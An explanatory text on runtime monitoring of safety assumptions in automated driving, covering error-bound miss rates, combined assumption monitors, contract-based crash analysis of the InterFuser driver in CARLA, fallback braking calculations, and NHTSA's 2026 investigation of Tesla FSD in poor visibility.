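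However, the guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. Suppose the car drives for four and a half minutes on an easy road, and its errors are so small that the bound covers all 2,700 frames. By then α has risen to 14.5%, which has narrowed the bound and made it more likely to miss large errors. The car then approaches an overturned lorry, and the bound misses in all 30 frames of the approach. That makes 30 misses in 2,730 frames, or 1.1%, so the inequality still holds, although the car may have hit the lorry.

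An engineer can prevent this by never letting α rise above 0.01. The inequality then applies from any starting point, so at most three of any 30 successive frames can be misses. However, two or three misses in quick succession make the bound infinite. The planner then has to assume that the obstacle could be directly ahead, so a few moderate errors can cause an emergency stop.

The rule also needs prompt feedback on whether the last bound missed. This suits prediction better than perception, because the car can observe where the pedestrian went. Still, a bound on the pedestrian's position two seconds ahead gets its first correction 20 frames late. For a distance estimate, the label arrives when the car is close to the obstacle, so the correction can only help with the next obstacle.

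### Several uncertain assumptions at once

A contract usually has several assumptions, and the monitor for each of them may be unsure. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) address this in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They write the conditions under which a safety proof applies as a logical formula, such as "the friction is as assumed and the sensor noise is as assumed". A separate monitor estimates the probability that each condition holds, and a function matched to the formula combines the estimates. (They call these probabilities confidences, which is a different use of the word from the confidence of a test.)

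Each monitor should be calibrated, meaning that a condition holds in 90% of the moments when its monitor reports 90%. Even then, the combined probability that all the conditions hold may not be calibrated. The choice between adding the failure probabilities and multiplying the probabilities that each condition holds matters more here than in a design-time proof, because probabilities during a drive can be much lower. For five conditions at 90% each, adding failures gives a combined probability of 50% and multiplying gives 59%, but the true figure could be 90% if the conditions always fail together. Fog, a wet road and weak lidar returns tend to occur together, so multiplying would often make the car stop relying on the contract when it still applies.

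Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the calibration error of the combined figure. They treat overestimates separately because these are the errors that endanger a vehicle. In simulations of the mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. Like an error bound, the combined figure is reliable only in conditions that its calibration data contain. A broken assumption means only that the proof no longer applies, so a monitor of assumptions will raise many alarms in situations that end without an accident.

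### Which component failed

In a simulator, the true distance is available, so a monitor can check every contract in the chain. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, used these checks to identify which part of a driving system causes its crashes. They tested InterFuser, an existing AI driver, in CARLA on a three-lane motorway with two other cars. They used a model checker to generate 144 traffic situations and simulated each in two kinds of weather.

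Their contracts resemble those of the braking car. Perception must locate each other car to within 2 m along the road, place it in the correct lane, and never report it as behind when it is in front. Control must brake whenever the reported distance is no more than the braking distance plus a margin. The car as a whole must brake whenever the true distance is that short. Goyal and colleagues proved that the contracts for the parts imply those for the whole car, then checked them all on the 288 recorded runs.

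| Contract | Runs with a violation | Crashes with a violation in the final danger phase |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 62 | 62 |
| Car brakes when in true danger | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |

Perception violated its contract in 169 runs, but only 62 runs ended in a crash. The contracts require correct behaviour at every moment, so one second of incorrect behaviour in a run of at least 30 s violates them. To separate causes from harmless errors, Goyal and colleagues looked only at the last uninterrupted period of danger before each crash. The right-hand column shows the results.

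The contract violations usually did not single out one faulty component. In 57 crashes, the car failed to brake in true danger at some point during that last period. Perception and control had both broken their contracts in 51 of them, perception alone in five and control alone in one. Control consists of a planner, which computes how far the car can safely drive, and a decision step, which applies the brakes. Both had failed in 41 of the 52 crashes where control broke its contract. Perception errors often occurred when another car was only partly in the lane.

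Three further crashes occurred even though the car and its parts had broken no contract in the final phase, a combination the proof should rule out. In these runs, another car hit the test car from behind and pushed it forwards, and the simulator's crash sensor recorded a frontal collision. Monitoring had therefore revealed an error in the translation of the contract rather than in the car.

By the study's criterion, the car could still have braked in time during the danger phase of only one crash. The criterion is cautious because it assumes that the car in front is stationary. The number may also be so low partly because InterFuser's perception doesn't report anything beyond 20 m. The contracts accept this limit and count a car as "ahead" only within that range. With the assumed braking of 4.6 m/s², a car can stop within 20 m from at most 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h. A faster car approaching a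 stationary obstacle is already too close to stop when any of these contracts first applies, and the monitor will not identify the short range as a cause.

Most of these checks need the simulator's true positions, so they can't run in a customer's car. The decision step's contract can be checked there because it requires braking whenever the planner's own figure indicates danger, and the car has access to both the figure and the brake command. The decision step broke this contract before 45 of the 62 crashes. A simple program in the car could have detected those violations and applied the brakes, though in most cases too late to avoid the crash entirely.

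### What the car can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car has a safer way to continue. The mildest response is to widen the error bound and brake earlier, which works as long as the detector still finds the obstacle.

If the detector may overlook the obstacle, the car needs a weaker contract that it can still satisfy. Suppose that in fog the estimator can guarantee only to detect obstacles within 30 m, with an error of up to 4 m. The car then has 26 m in which to react and stop. With the usual delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², its speed v has to satisfy

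0.5·v + v²/16 ≤ 26

which allows 16.8 m/s, or about 60 km/h. Engineers have to prove this fallback and collect evidence for it in fog before the manufacturer sells the car.

Switching contracts also takes time. Slowing from 20 to 16.8 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 1.6 s and about 30 m, which is as far as the car can now detect an obstacle. If the monitor raises the alarm only after the old contract has failed, neither contract protects the car over that distance. Either the monitor has to react while the fog is still thickening, which causes more false alarms, or the car has to brake harder.

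Stopping is the last resort, and it isn't always safe. A gentle stop from 20 m/s takes 10 s and 100 m. A car stopped in a motorway lane in fog is an obstacle for everyone behind it, and driving to the hard shoulder requires the perception that has just become unreliable. Radar, or another sensor with a different weakness from the one that failed, can provide the perception for this last manoeuvre.

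Driver assistance systems hand control to the driver instead. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 s to understand an alert and start braking. At 20 m/s, the car covers 30 m in that time and needs another 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so the alert has to come at least 2.75 s before the car would reach the obstacle. If the alert comes only 2 s before, 10 m remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 8 · 10) ≈ 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h.

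### Tesla and reduced visibility

US regulators are investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), whose safety depends on an alert of this kind. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. It perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. In contract terms, this software monitors the assumption that visibility is adequate, and the driver is the fallback.

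The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD system in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Because no error bound covers a vehicle the system misses, a working visibility monitor may be the only source of a warning.

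Monitoring is difficult because the monitor relies on the same cameras as the perception system it checks. In fog, a picture of a road with a hidden car can look much like a picture of an empty road. Radar could reveal the difference, but a system with only cameras can compare the picture only with earlier ones.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for the delays that make up the time budget of such a handover. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Answering that question requires labelled recordings of drives in which the alarm stayed silent, because a monitor's alarms don't show which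 conditions it missed.

NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed and false alarms. It wants to know how many times each of two versions of the monitor was right and wrong, and whether updates that reduced needless braking in poor visibility led to more missed cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A less noticeable alert may make false alarms less annoying, but it is likely to lengthen the 1.5 s in the example when the alarm is real.

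Tesla has since changed both the monitor and the camera processing. It began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of vision from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars have it. Such a change could make the contract easier to keep, but it also alters the images the monitor receives, so NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds afterwards.

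The fallback assumes that the driver is attentive, which a second camera in the cabin monitors. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla's manual states that this monitoring doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. A low sun can therefore disable both safeguards at once, because it blinds the road cameras and makes drivers put on sunglasses. Drivers must also expect that they may need to intervene. NHTSA asks Tesla to account for a post in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the system "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a claim that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

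This evidence does not yet give a failure rate, because nine crashes could be many or few depending on how far the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for the mileage in each driving mode but not for the share driven in fog or glare. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer the question about needless braking. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The timeline that Digital Trends published in October 2026 lists neither a recall for this problem nor an end to the investigation.
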